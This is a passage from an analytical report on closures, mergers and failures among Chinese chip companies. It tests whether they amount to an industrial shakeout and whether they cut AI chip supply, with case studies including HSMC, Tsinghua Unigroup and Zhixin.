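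The weeks missing from the end of 2023 and 2024 account for perhaps 5,000 of these. Some of the others may be old companies that added chips to their business scope, which would put them in the category without a new registration. With AI chips in the news, companies had plenty of reason to do this. Qichacha may also have widened its search. gmt8press reports that registrations rose every year for a decade, but the earlier figures show a fall from about 66,000 in 2023 to 52,401 by mid-December 2024. The last 18 days of 2024 could not have made up the difference, so Qichacha seems to have revised its older numbers or changed what it counts.

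This mismatch has a limited effect on the comparison between 2023 and 2024, since those figures were published a year apart in much the same form. If the missing companies were already on the register at the start of 2024, the closure rate for that year was lower than 6.5%. With 50,000 more companies, it would be 5.3%. The mismatch is a bigger problem for anyone who divides a closure total for 2025 or 2026 by the latest count of companies. The closure rate could appear to fall suddenly, entirely because of a new search rule.

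Li quotes an unnamed industry observer who sensibly said of the 2022 figures that the number of registered companies does not measure the chip industry's rise or fall very accurately but can show trends. Given the mismatch, even the trends deserve some caution after 2024.

### The census of design companies

The best available count of real chip companies covers only design companies. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association presents it late each year at ICCAD, the design industry's conference. Stewart Randall, a consultant who attends the conference, gives the company numbers up to 2025 in TechNode's *China’s chip design progress in 2025* (2025). Sales for 2025 and the number of larger companies come from Anue (2025), a Taiwanese financial news site, and the newest results come from Beijing Daily's *今年国产芯片销售额预计超1.58万亿元* (2026).

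| Year | Design companies | With sales above 100 million yuan | Total sales (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,451 | – | – |
| 2024 | 3,626 | 731 | about 646 billion |
| 2025 | 3,901 | 831 | 836 billion |
| 2026 | about 4,324 | 947 | 1,583 billion |

The sales figures for 2025 and 2026 are forecasts, since Wei announces them before the year is over, and the 2024 figure is inferred from the 2025 growth rate. The 2026 total must cover design companies only, because the 89.4% growth that Beijing Daily reports is relative to the 2025 design total. The newspaper nonetheless describes the 2026 total as sales of the whole chip industry.

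The number of design companies grew by 5% in 2024, 8% in 2025 and 11% in 2026. Over the same period, the closures counted by Qichacha reached their highest published level. There are now about 4,300 design companies, roughly 1% of the more than 410,000 chip-related companies in the keyword category. A very bad year for designers would therefore barely change the closure total, and the total could jump without any designers closing.

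The census has problems too. According to TechNode, 2,061 of its 3,901 companies had sales below about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in 2025, which would pay for a small engineering team but not for developing an advanced chip. Only 39 had more than 1,000 employees. Counts of the larger companies also differ. Anue's report of Wei's speech lists 80 design companies in Shenzhen with sales above 100 million yuan in 2025, while the city's association later counted 109. Some companies may have beaten Wei's November forecast, or the two associations may define design companies differently. There is no comparable yearly census of foundries, packaging firms or equipment makers.

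The most serious limitation for the study of failure is that the census gives a net change. The number of companies that left is:

exits = companies at the start + new companies − companies at the end

The published census does not give the number of new design companies, so the number that left cannot be calculated from it. The total rose by 423 between 2025 and 2026. If 600 new companies appeared, 177 left, which is 4.5% of the 2025 total. If 1,000 appeared, 577 left, or 14.8%. The increase does show that design companies as a group are not disappearing.

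### What a failure rate would need

To calculate a true failure rate, a researcher would need a list of named companies that were actually in the chip business on a given date. The list behind Wei's census would work for chip designers if his association published it. The researcher could then look up each company a year later and record what had happened to it. Every Chinese company has a unique registration code, so the researcher could still find those that had changed their name or address.

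The hard part would be deciding what counts as failure. If a competitor buys a company, the company may leave the register while its engineers carry on with the same chip, which is not a failure for supply. A company that has dismissed its staff and stopped selling has failed, even if it stays on the register for another five years. The researcher would therefore need evidence of activity, such as the number of employees for whom a company pays social insurance, which many Chinese companies disclose in their annual filings. Sales or orders placed with a foundry would be better evidence, but private companies rarely publish either.

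None of the closure totals separates bankruptcies from other closures, and there seems to be no published count of bankruptcies among chip companies. Court records would help identify the companies that failed with unpaid debts. Chinese courts post bankruptcy cases on a national website, so it should be possible to search for every company on the list. The result would be a minimum, because many insolvent companies never reach a court. Their owners stop responding, and creditors who expect to recover nothing may not think a court case worth the cost.

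Even a good failure rate would give a five-person designer of remote-control chips the same weight as a maker of AI accelerators. To measure the effect on supply, a researcher would have to weight each company by its output and find out whether another company took over its customers and foundry orders. For AI chips, this would be less work than it sounds because so few companies make them. Those companies' individual histories are a much better guide to AI chip supply than the total of 14,648 closures.

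## Whether the exits fit the pattern of an industrial shakeout

Hutcheson's case that the closures are healthy depends on the idea of a shakeout. Economists have studied shakeouts in products as different as tyres and penicillin, and their work makes the idea precise enough to check. A shakeout is a steep fall in the number of producers, whereas the ordinary entry and exit of firms in every industry can go on for years without changing that number much.

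### How an industry sheds its producers

Michael Gort and Steven Klepper set out the standard account of shakeouts in 1982, using the histories of 46 products. They divided a product's life into five stages according to whether the number of firms making it was rising or falling. In *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms*, Agarwal and Gort (1996) used an American trade directory to measure how many firms entered and left the markets for 25 products at each stage. The entry and exit rates below are averages, as a share of the firms in the market a year earlier.

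| Stage | Number of producers | Entry per year | Exit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A handful | 39% | 8% |
| 2 | Rises fast | 21% | 5% |
| 3 | Levels off | 6% | 7% |
| 4 (shakeout) | Falls | 5% | 11% |
| 5 | No strong trend | 9% | 6% |

A shakeout therefore requires entry to fall sharply as well as exit to rise. Qichacha's totals don't fit that pattern. They imply that about 6.5% of chip-related companies closed in 2024, below the 8% average that Agarwal and Gort found across all stages, while new registrations came to about 23% of existing companies. Those are roughly the rates of stage 2, but the resemblance is only suggestive because a business register and a directory of manufacturers measure different things.

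The rise and fall in the number of producers is common but not universal. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, found it in 25 of 33 products. In a shakeout, the number of producers commonly falls by half or more, according to Klepper and Miller (1995), in *Entry, Exit, and Shakeouts in the United States in New Manufactured Products*. Output generally keeps rising, according to Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, because survivors and newcomers replace the departing firms' capacity.

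The timing of shakeouts varies widely, from two years after the first sale for fluorescent lamps to 63 years for zippers. Jovanovic and Tse find that shakeouts come sooner where prices fall faster. They explain that fast technical progress makes equipment obsolete sooner, and owners may quit rather than pay for new machines. Transistors are the product closest to chips in their data, and that industry reached the middle of its shakeout about 15 years after entry took off. If China's boom dates from the state plan of 2014, the same interval would end in 2029. That date is an unreliable guide, because the early transistor makers were building a new industry and Chinese firms entered an old one.

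American tyre makers went through an especially severe shakeout. There were 157 of them in 1917, according to Buenstorf and Klepper's *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*. Another 249 entered by 1922, when the total peaked at 278, but only 122 were left by 1929. Output still rose, from 33 million tyres in 1920 to 78 million in 1928 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1933). The exit rate averaged 7.6% a year up to 1922 and 19.7% from then until 1930. More than 56% of the firms that entered between 1917 and 1922 lasted less than five years, and by 1931 the four biggest producers had 79% of the market.

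### Why the large firms pull ahead

In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994) traced the tyre shakeout to the Banbury mixer of 1916, which blends rubber with chemicals and, they argued, made larger factories more efficient. In their model, an invention draws firms in, and those that fail to master the new technology have to leave.

Buenstorf and Klepper checked this against some 12,600 American tyre patents. If the mixer had set off a race to innovate, tyre makers should have been patenting improvements around it. Only 17 of the patents mention Banbury, and Banbury was the inventor on 15 of them. The cord tyre, a more durable design, appears in 152. Firms already making cord tyres in 1920 later had an annual exit rate 52% lower than firms that weren't. So technology did affect which firms survived, but Jovanovic and MacDonald probably chose the wrong invention.

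*Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (Klepper, 1996) explains shakeouts without relying on a single major invention. The cost of a firm's research doesn't depend on how much it sells, but the benefit grows with every unit sold. Suppose a process improvement costs 5 million yuan to develop and saves 10 yuan a chip. It pays for itself within a year only if the firm sells at least 500,000 chips. A firm that sells a million chips a year saves 10 million yuan, so it goes ahead. A firm that sells 10,000 saves only 100,000 yuan a year, so the improvement would be a poor investment.

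Suppose both firms initially earned 4 yuan a chip. The large firm expands, and the extra supply pushes the price down by 5 yuan. The small firm now loses 1 yuan on every chip it sells, while the large one earns 9 after paying for the research. In Klepper's later version of the model, which Buenstorf and Klepper describe, rivals can copy each improvement for free one period later. This doesn't save the small firm, because by then the large one is working on the next improvement.

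The same model shows how much research each firm should do. A firm with output *Q* that spends *r* on research lowers its unit cost by *a* × *g*(*r*), where *a* is how productive its research is and *g* rises more and more slowly as spending grows. Its gain is

*a* × *g*(*r*) × *Q* − *r*

and it should stop spending when the last yuan brings in exactly one yuan, which happens when *a* × *g*′(*r*) × *Q* = 1. A larger *Q* justifies more research. Early entrants have had longer to grow, so they do the most research, have the lowest costs and grow further, until the newest and least capable firms can't cover their costs. The tyre data fit this well. In the 1920s the five largest firms had 66% of the market but 81% of the patents that belonged to tyre companies.

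The same arithmetic applies to chip designers, even though they don't run factories. Developing a layout that needs less silicon, or the software that makes an AI chip usable, costs about the same for ten thousand chips as for ten million.

Another explanation, which doesn't require innovation, may fit China's founding boom better. Buenstorf and Klepper describe a theory by Horvath and others in which unexpectedly high profits set off a rush of entry. The new firms learn how good they are only by operating, and the weak ones leave at about the same time a few years later. This can't fully explain the shakeout in tyres, because cord tyres still made a difference among firms of the same age. It might explain much more in China, where the chip shortage of 2020 and 2021 made almost any supplier look promising.

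### Applying the tests to China

These histories suggest three tests for a shakeout: the number of producers should fall, their combined output should rise, and that output should become concentrated in fewer firms. The first test rules out ordinary churn, and the second rules out a collapse. The third shows whether the strongest survivors, rather than new small firms, took over the business.

The number of chip designers in China is clearly growing, whereas in a shakeout it would fall. The industry's census shows the number growing faster each year since 2024. Gao (2023) also reports a rise of 208 in 2023, which makes the 2026 total a third higher than the 2022 total. Gort and Klepper would place such an industry early in stage 2, well before any shakeout. Like the registry, the narrow count therefore shows growth, and it indicates that the industry is expanding rather than just replacing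 firms that exit.

Output easily fits the pattern of a shakeout if sales are a fair measure of it. According to Anue, Wei Shaojun told the 2025 design conference that the sector's sales had grown by an average of 19.6% a year since 2006 without a single decline. The sales forecast for 2026 is almost double the 2025 figure, though some of that increase may come from higher prices instead of more chips.

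Concentration is harder to judge, because Beijing Daily's account of the 2026 census gives no market share for the largest companies. But most of the growth probably went to firms that were already large. Sales rose by 89% in 2026, while the number of companies selling more than 100 million yuan a year rose by only 14%. If every company had grown at the industry's pace, all those with sales above 53 million yuan in 2025 would have crossed that line. Many companies should have been close enough to do so, since TechNode's figures imply that about 1,000 had sales of between 10 and 100 million yuan. Yet the number of companies below the line also grew, from 2,895 in 2024 to 3,377 in 2026.

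The total number of designers could also hide several shakeouts. Gort and Klepper studied one product at a time and counted a firm as exiting when it stopped making that product, even if it stayed in business. Chinese designers make many products with very different prospects. Caixin reports that AI chips are in high demand, while microcontrollers (the small processors inside appliances and cars) and analog chips (which handle signals such as sound and voltage) suffer from severe oversupply and price wars. Between 2022 and 2024, China's imports of American analog chips rose by 37% as their price fell by 52%. The number of analog designers could be shrinking while AI start-ups push the total up. For AI chips, the bigger problem is that a company can leave the market without closing, for example by abandoning its AI processor and going back to selling camera chips.

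Some firms are failing outright. According to Caixin's AI-generated digest of its own article, nearly 600 semiconductor-related bankruptcy cases had been registered nationwide by October 2025. Published counts of chip bankruptcies are rare, but the digest doesn't include a start date for this one or a definition of "semiconductor-related". Even if all 600 cases had been registered in a single year, they would equal about 4% of the closures Qichacha counted in 2024.

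No yearly census covers foundries and equipment makers, so most of the evidence about them concerns mergers and plans. Foundry output has risen, with Caixin describing years of factory building and a worldwide glut of mature-node chips. The number of independent producers has hardly changed, and the details of the mergers show why.

The most drastic consolidation plan is for equipment makers. TrendForce's *China's A-Share Chip M&A Boom* (2025) cites a report in the South Korean newspaper ETNews that Beijing wants to merge more than 200 of them into 10, which would remove 95% of the producers. The number of American tyre makers fell by 82%, from 278 to 49, over 28 years that included the Great Depression. The figure of 10 is second-hand and may be more an aspiration than a policy. In November 2026 the industry's own officials were still complaining that dozens of companies made near-identical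 machines, so equipment makers have not met the test of a falling number of firms.

### What the mergers have changed

Chinese regulators have made takeovers easier since 2024, and companies have responded by announcing more of them. Caixin counted 93 chip acquisitions announced in the first nine months of 2025, a third more than a year earlier.

The value of these deals is much less certain. Caixin puts it at 54.9 billion yuan, almost 50% more than a year earlier, which implies about 37 billion for the same months of 2024. TrendForce reports more than 400 billion yuan for all of 2024. The two totals must cover different things, and at least one of the underlying prices looks wrong. Caixin's digest reports that Naura, a large equipment maker, paid 31.4 billion yuan for control of Kingsemi. But in March 2025 Naura agreed to pay 1.69 billion yuan for 9.5% of Kingsemi, which values the whole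 company at only about 18 billion.

Some announced deals also do not result in mergers. Chen Junjie's *筹划20个月终告吹！利扬芯片终止收购国芯微* (2026) describes how the chip-testing company Leadyo spent 20 months examining a smaller firm in Chongqing, then gave up without signing a binding contract or paying anything. DIGITIMES's *YMTC Holdings exits XMC as state-backed Optics Valley investor takes control* (2026) covers a deal that separates two memory companies. The table gives the latest reported status of these and other deals.

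| Deal | What it involves | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC and SMNC | SMIC buys the 49% of its Beijing subsidiary that it doesn't own | Probably approved or completed by May 2026 |
| Hua Hong and HLMC | Hua Hong buys 97.5% of a sister company | Announced August 2025 |
| Naura and Kingsemi | Naura takes control of another equipment maker | Control acquired June 2025 |
| AMEC and a smaller equipment maker | AMEC takes control | Control acquired May 2026 |
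| YMTC's parent and XMC | The parent sells its 39% stake to a Wuhan state-backed investor | Before the merger regulator in June 2026 |
| Goodix and Yunyinggu | Takeover | Dropped March 2025 |
| Ingenic and Fremont Micro Devices | Takeover | Dropped March 2025 |
| Leadyo and Guoxinwei | Takeover | Dropped September 2026 |

The entry for SMIC is inferred from a headline. On 12 May 2026, National Business Daily reported that a 40.6-billion-yuan foundry acquisition had "landed", which can mean that it was either approved or completed. The headline did not name the buyer, but SMIC's purchase is the most likely match.

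The two foundry deals do little to reduce the number of competitors. SMIC already controlled SMNC, and the sellers were the Big Fund (the main national chip investor) and local government bodies. Hua Hong and HLMC already belonged to the same group, which had promised in 2023 to combine them. Both deals may improve management, and HLMC's factory should help Hua Hong concentrate on 28-nanometre and finer processes, but neither deal closes a competitor or adds production capacity.

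Naura's takeover of Kingsemi combined two separate companies that sold different products. Kingsemi makes machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop the exposed pattern, while Naura's machines etch, clean and heat wafers and deposit thin films on them. The purchase widened Naura's catalogue but did not remove any of the dozens of duplicate producers that the industry's leaders complain about. The merger that Hygon, a processor designer, and Sugon, a server maker, announced in May 2025 also involved companies with different products. It was to create a group worth more than 200 billion yuan without reducing the number of chip designers.

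Mergers between direct rivals seem to be harder to complete. TrendForce, citing Chinese media, attributes the failure of the Goodix and Ingenic deals mainly to disagreements over price and conflicting interests. The state can most easily consolidate companies it already owns, and that kind of consolidation least resembles a shakeout.

### Whether exit selects the better firms

A shakeout improves an industry only if the least productive firms leave. In *Not-so-Cleansing Recessions* (2025), a theoretical paper about downturns, founders don't know how productive their firm will be when they enter, but they do know when they decide whether to leave. New firms are therefore a random mix, and exit removes the worst of them. The benefit can fade once conditions improve, because the next entrants are another random mix. China is adding hundreds of chip design firms a year, so even if closures removed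 the weakest firms, they would have to keep pace with the arrival of untested ones.

State support can allow a firm to survive despite poor performance. The small firm in the example above loses 1 yuan on each of its 10,000 chips, so a city grant of 10,000 yuan a year would keep it open. Its chips would stay on the market and help hold down the price, and a better firm without a grant might close instead. The number of firms could then fall, as the test requires, even though the weaker firm survived.

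The best evidence on who gets Chinese subsidies comes from *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022). Since 2007 China's listed companies have had to disclose the direct subsidies they receive, and by 2018 the yearly total had grown from $4 billion to $29 billion. *Picking Winners?* uses a language model to sort the subsidies disclosed up to 2018 into seven types by stated purpose. It then estimates each firm's total-factor productivity, meaning how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and compares the subsidies with productivity before and after the firm received them.

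Less productive firms received more in subsidies, and their productivity then grew more slowly than that of other firms. Even subsidies meant for research or new equipment showed no positive link with later productivity growth. Employment rose, but SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a Stanford summary of the research, reports that the extra jobs later declined, possibly because firms had inflated their headcount to qualify. It also reports that a firm's size was the best predictor of a subsidy.

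This is a serious reason to doubt that Beijing will pick the right chip firms, but it isn't conclusive. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. Officials may subsidize firms that are already in trouble, in which case that trouble, rather than the subsidy, partly explains their slow growth afterwards. The data leave out cheap loans, tax breaks and state shareholdings, which matter a great deal in the chip industry. They also cover all industries and stop just before the chip boom. A chip company partway through a five-year development project will look unproductive by this measure even if the project is good.

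The subsidies look better in studies of innovation. *Picking 'winners' in China* (Howell, 2017) found that they reduced firms' economic performance but encouraged innovation in higher-technology industries. *Do Innovation Subsidies Make Chinese Firms More Innovative?* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues) found that recipients obtained more patents, but also that the money went disproportionately to state-owned and politically connected firms, with connections mattering more than ownership. Firms can easily produce patents to satisfy officials, so productivity is probably the better measure of the subsidies' effect.

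The choice of method can change the answer. Branstetter and colleagues describe two studies of Innofund, a grant programme for small technology firms, which are closer to chip start-ups than listed companies are. One team matched recipients with similar firms and found that the grants went to more productive companies and made them more productive still. The other used the programme's internal records and a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below a cut-off, and found no effect on survival, patents or venture funding. The second study's method is more convincing because firms near the cut-off should differ in little besides the grant, while matched firms may differ in unrecorded ways.

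China also backed shipbuilding on a large scale. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur concluded in a 2019 study, summarised by Branstetter and colleagues, that the subsidies greatly increased output and world market share but produced little long-term profit, little innovation and few benefits for other Chinese industries. They judged that the costs outweighed the gains. That is a poor result by Hutcheson's standard, which uses profit to separate good firms from bad, but a partial success if the government mainly wanted ships.

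Beijing might accept the same trade-off for AI chips, getting a lot of output from firms that would not survive on their own. But a shipyard with enough money could buy steel and engines on the world market, while a Chinese foundry can't buy ASML's most advanced machines at any price, even if Beijing tolerates its losses.

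## What production was lost when factories and chipmakers failed

The amount of money lost when a chip company fails is a poor measure of how many chips are lost. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC), the venture that prompted the planning agency's 2020 complaint about unqualified entrants, planned to spend 128 billion yuan but never began production. Zhixin Semiconductor, a much smaller designer of car chips in Hefei, missed deliveries in the summer of 2026, and its customers were looking for substitutes within weeks.

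The table covers seven companies outside the data-centre AI chip business that failed, closed or ran into serious trouble.

| Company | What happened | Output lost | Who replaced it | Link to AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSMC | Dismissed all staff in 2021, factory unfinished | None | Nobody needed to | Planned to reach 7 nm, the node of recent Ascend chips |
| Laixin | A court could not reach it in 2026 | None reported | – | None known |
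| Tsinghua Unigroup | Defaulted in 2020; new owners in 2022 | Two planned memory factories | The working businesses carried on | One of the two would have made DRAM |
| Guangnaxin | Staff petitioned for its bankruptcy in 2026 | Up to 1 billion phone filters a year | Not reported | None |
| Tengrui | Bankruptcy case under review in 2026 | Up to 10,000 silicon carbide wafers a year | Not reported | None known |
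| Zhixin | Ran short of cash in 2026 | Some car-chip deliveries from June | NXP, for some customers | None for data centres |
| Zeku | OPPO closed it in 2023 | Image and audio chips for OPPO products | Outside suppliers | A small AI processor for phone photos |

Nobody has reported that any of these cases interrupted a working supply of data-centre AI chips, or of parts for them. But the list is skewed towards failures that involve a large sum or famous customers, because news sites cover those. A small company that supplies valves or coatings to SMIC could close without anyone writing about it.

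### Factories that never made a chip

HSMC started in late 2017 with backing from the Wuhan government. It planned to make processors at 14 nanometres and then at 7 and below. In November 2019 a local court suspended HSMC's right to use the factory site because of a dispute with one of the project's engineering companies. In late July 2020 the local government warned in a report that the project could stall at any moment because it lacked 112.3 billion of the planned 128 billion yuan. HSMC could not get national support either, because it had not finished acquiring its land or completed its environmental reports. By November 2020 the district government had taken full control, and in early 2021 the company dismissed its entire staff.

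HSMC never reached production, so no customer had to find another supplier when it failed. On the 2020 figures, it had raised at most 15.7 billion yuan, about an eighth of what it needed. That is roughly $2.3 billion, or 1.5% of the more than $150 billion in state chip funding that China has announced. HSMC was one of six multibillion-dollar chip projects that failed between 2019 and 2021, so the total waste was much larger, but any of the others that never reached production also left no customers in need of a new supplier.

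The years lost on HSMC may have mattered more than the money, although a new company would probably not have reached 7 nanometres in time. HSMC existed before the October 2022 US controls on chipmaking machines. A competent company with the same backing could have ordered machines that Chinese foundries now struggle to get, and China might have another 7-nanometre foundry today. This is the best argument for counting HSMC as a loss to AI chips, but it depends on a competent company having been available to take the money. SMIC had been making chips since the early 2000s and still found 7 nanometres difficult.

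Laixin Semiconductor, a smaller and more obscure example, signed an agreement in March 2020 to build a 1.7-billion-yuan plant in Chongqing. The first phase would have processed 100,000 wafers a month, grinding them thinner and adding bumps, the tiny metal contacts that connect a chip to its package. The second phase would have packaged power chips, which switch and convert electric current.

Six years later, a court could not reach Laixin through any channel, according to MyDrivers' *17亿元打水漂！史上最惨半导体项目暴雷* (2026). Laixin's supervisor, an officer who monitors the directors, had sued to be removed from the company's registration record. The court ordered Laixin to make the change but had to announce the ruling in a public notice. Another notice, from July 2026, showed that an appraisal of the factory building's rent had begun.

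The 1.7 billion yuan that the headline describes as wasted was the project's planned budget, and nobody has published what Laixin actually spent. MyDrivers found no official notice of a shutdown, asset sale or bankruptcy, and it mentions no shipments. AI chips also need bumping, but local officials wanted the plant for Chongqing's power-chip industry. Laixin appears to be defunct, but the lawsuit implies that it is still on the company register, so closure totals may not yet include it.

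### The owner of working businesses

Tsinghua Unigroup was a different kind of failure because it owned companies that had products and customers. It began in 1988 as an offshoot of Tsinghua University in Beijing and grew into a conglomerate, largely by buying other companies. In 2013 and 2014 it bought two phone-chip companies that became UNISOC, China's largest designer of mobile phone chips. In 2016 it founded YMTC, which makes flash memory, the long-term storage in phones and computers. It also spent about $2.3 billion on a controlling stake in a network equipment maker and $2.6 billion on Linxens, a French maker of smart-card components.

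In November 2020 Unigroup failed to repay $198 million of bonds, which triggered defaults on others. By July 2021 it had defaulted on $3.6 billion, and one of its creditors, Huishang Bank, asked for it to go into bankruptcy. Analysts estimated that it had barely $8 billion of assets against $30 billion of debt. Unigroup was reorganised rather than broken up. In July 2022 all of its shares passed to a new holding company, whose largest shareholder is a state-owned fund from Anhui province. UNISOC stayed in the group, while YMTC left and came under state-backed investors centred in Hubei, YMTC's home province.

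UNISOC's revenue was 11.7 billion yuan in 2021, the year its parent's bankruptcy case began. Its customers could evidently still buy chips, though the figure doesn't show whether UNISOC would have invested more under a healthier owner. Creditors bore most of the damage, and courts are still resolving the disputes. In May 2026 a court in the British Virgin Islands set aside a $125.9 million payment that a Unigroup company had made to Linxens three days before another bond default.

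Unigroup did lose some future production. In January 2022 news agencies reported that it had scrapped plans for two memory factories, a $24 billion flash plant in Chengdu and a DRAM plant in Chongqing. Of all these cases, the DRAM plant is the most relevant to the current shortage of AI chips, because the high-bandwidth memory used in them is made of stacked DRAM. But Unigroup would first have had to make good ordinary DRAM and then master stacking, so it is impossible to say whether the plant would have produced any high-bandwidth memory by now.

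The case fits the shakeout reading better than the threat reading. The owner failed because it had borrowed too much, and perhaps also because of theft. China's anti-corruption agency accused Zhao Weiguo, Unigroup's former chairman, of making the company buy from his relatives and friends at inflated prices, and in 2025 he received a suspended death sentence for corruption. The businesses that customers depended on survived, but they had the state's help, so their survival doesn't prove that they were the best companies in their markets.

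### Small factories with unpaid staff

Guangnaxin, a company in Guangzhou, made radio-frequency filters, which let a phone separate the signal it needs from others in the air. It began building its factory two months after its founding in January 2020 and was in volume production by the end of that year. Twenty-five of its employees asked a Guangzhou court in 2026 to liquidate the company because it could not pay its debts, according to RFID World's *年产能10亿！这家射频芯片厂商申请破产* (2026).

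Guangnaxin could make 1 billion filters a year, but each phone needs many of them. The company had once expected to make 5 to 10 billion a year by 2023, or about 10% of the world market. By that estimate, its actual capacity was 1% or 2% of the market, and its sales may have been lower. Known debt-enforcement cases against it totaled 15 million yuan, a small sum for a factory with almost 300 major machines. RFID World does not report whether the court accepted the petition or who now supplies Guangnaxin's customers. Japanese and American companies lead this market, so some of the business may have gone abroad.

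None of this directly affects AI chips, because data-centre processors have no radio and do not need these filters. An AI chip designer also could not have taken over Guangnaxin's line, because it handled six-inch wafers of a special crystal and AI chips are made from twelve-inch silicon wafers.

Tengrui Microelectronics, a power-chip company in Shenzhen, had only reached small-scale production. MyDrivers' *8.3亿项目刚布局就破产！功率半导体企业腾睿微电子倒在黎明前* (2026) reports that a court has a bankruptcy case under review, although the headline says the company has already gone bankrupt. In 2023 Tengrui completed a pilot line that could make 10,000 wafers a year from silicon carbide, a material that handles high voltages better than silicon. It hoped to reach 100,000 wafers a year by 2026. It had also planned an 830-million-yuan project in Lanzhou, although its registered capital was less than 6 million yuan.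 In May 2026 arbitrators ordered it to pay about 40,000 yuan in wages.

AI depends indirectly on power chips, because every server needs them to convert its electricity supply. The German chipmaker Infineon earned about €2.2 billion from data-centre power products in its 2026 financial year and expects almost €4 billion in the next, according to a November 2026 article on TMTPost. If many power-chip makers failed, data-centre construction could therefore slow. But there is no sign that Tengrui sold chips to data centres, and a pilot line would have been a very small supplier.

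### How Zhixin ran out of chips

Zhixin designs the microcontrollers that run a car's lights, windows, wipers and air conditioning. Its founder, Yi Shenghai, previously managed the car-processor business in China and South Asia at NXP, a Dutch company and one of the leaders in this market. Zhixin says its chips have gone into vehicles from more than ten carmakers, including SAIC, Geely and Li Auto. It owns no factory and buys wafers from TSMC. Auto Business Review's *合肥明星芯片公司断供调查* (2026) gives the fullest account of its troubles, drawing on anonymous customers and industry insiders and on a 21-page supply statement that Zhixin sent customers in late June.

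One insider said Zhixin still had about 500 million yuan in cash in April 2025. But the company was spending heavily. It planned products for five process nodes, from 180 to 12 nanometres, and besides its Hefei headquarters it had offices in four other Chinese cities and in Germany. To win customers from foreign suppliers, it also charged low prices and, on some projects, gave away software that can cost millions of yuan. Zhixin has not published accounts that would show exactly where the cash went.

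A designer has to pay for wafers long before it can sell the chips made from them. Zhixin said in its statement that TSMC takes four to five months to deliver wafers, which then need packaging and testing. According to people familiar with its purchasing, Zhixin stopped placing its normal orders in about February 2026 and could not pay for another until April. Wafers ordered in February would have arrived in June or July, but TSMC scheduled the April order for August. A car-parts supplier told Auto Business Review that a batch due at the end of June never came, and another industry source thought Zhixin could now guarantee supplies only to some of its most important customers.

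Even so, Zhixin shipped 21.6 million chips in the first half of 2026, 24% more than a year earlier. Most of those chips must have come from wafers ordered before the gap. The company forecast another 34.8 million for the second half, which would have been 61% more than in the first half, just as the missing wafers began to reduce its supply.

In its statement, Zhixin admits the shortage but attributes it to a surge in demand for Chinese chips. It says one carmaker wanted to raise the domestic share of its chips from under 10% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, and orders for one export model rose from at most 5,000 chips a month to a request for 50,000. Zhixin also blames shortages of materials, slow deliveries of factory equipment, and foundries that favour AI chips over everything else.

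The demand surge is believable. Zhixin reported half-year orders of 230 million yuan and shipments of just over 120 million, although some of the remaining orders may not have been due yet. But Zhixin bought fewer wafers in February, when a company with a full order book and enough cash would have bought more. As evidence of delays at TSMC, Zhixin showed customers two orders, one placed in April for delivery in August and one placed in June for delivery in November. Both are within the normal delivery time given in Zhixin's own statement.

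The claim about AI is harder to dismiss completely. The head of STMicroelectronics, a European maker of car chips, warned in November 2026 that some foundries and packaging companies were moving resources to more profitable markets. TMTPost explains that AI processors and basic car components use different manufacturing processes, so they compete mainly for investment and for some packaging and testing. That competition could reduce the supply of car chips over several years. However, Zhixin has not identified any production line it shares with AI chips or any foundry notice cutting its allocation.

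The best evidence of a cash problem is in the statement itself. According to the statement, Zhixin had put all its funds into buying wafers since April and planned to order roughly 100 million yuan's worth or more from TSMC once new financing arrived in July. Yi did not reply to Auto Business Review, and the company did not answer National Business Daily, which two days later described the reports as unconfirmed.

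The rescue was supposed to total nearly 2 billion yuan. Hefei's state investment company had begun an audit and planned to put in 500 million yuan on 20 July, and investors from Chengdu would then add the same amount. Auto Business Review cautioned that the sums, investors and dates still needed checking. No public report since then has confirmed that any of the money arrived, so it is unknown whether Zhixin could place its big order or has caught up on deliveries.

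Zhixin's customers could get chips elsewhere, but not always from Chinese companies. Zhixin offered to help some of them switch temporarily to chips from NXP and other suppliers. More than 30 Chinese companies specialise in car microcontrollers, according to Huxiu's *车规级芯片的国产替换之路* (2026), but a full reliability test takes six to nine months, and one carmaker often won't accept another's results. Replacement can be much faster in an emergency. During the 2021 shortage, the parts supplier Lianchuang and the carmaker Wuling took about a month to build a car with a substitute braking system, though Lianchuang had already been working on the substitute chip.

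If Zhixin's customers went back to NXP, global chip supply fell little, but China lost some of its self-sufficiency in car chips. Huxiu puts the domestic share at 16.8% in 2025, up from 4.7% in 2022. There are no reports that a car factory stopped because Zhixin failed, though a single missing microcontroller can stop one.

Of the seven cases, Zhixin's best supports the view that company failures threaten supply, because a working supplier with growing sales failed to deliver. It also has features of a shakeout. Insiders told National Business Daily that some Chinese microcontroller makers were selling at or below cost, and that rivals had to follow. Yuntu, another car-chip designer, was losing about 50 million yuan a year when a Hangzhou company bought 85% of it in April 2026. Zhixin's shipments were rising, so carmakers wanted its chips at the prices it charged, but those prices may never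 have covered its costs.

Zhixin's difficulties probably did not change the number of AI chips in China's data centres. Its most advanced design is a 12-nanometre AI chip for cars. TSMC makes its wafers and does not supply Huawei, so any production slots Zhixin gave up could not go to Huawei's Ascend chips.

### A closure without a debt crisis

OPPO, one of China's largest phone makers, closed its chip subsidiary Zeku in May 2023, blaming the uncertain global economy and phone market. OPPO was still solvent but decided to stop paying for chip development.

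Zeku had designed and released an image processor for OPPO's phones and a wireless audio chip, both made by TSMC. OPPO lost those product lines and whatever Zeku would have developed next. It kept selling phones because it already bought their main processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek. The image processor contained circuits for AI arithmetic, but it used them to improve photos and video, and it could not have trained or run a large AI model in a data centre.

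The larger loss from Zeku's closure was its team of about 3,000 people, many of them experienced chip engineers. Whether China's AI chip industry gained or lost from the closure depends on where they went. If many joined AI chip designers, the closure helped relieve the shortage of senior talent that Wei Shaojun has described, but there is no public count of how many did.

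## Where chip firms get money, and how it runs out

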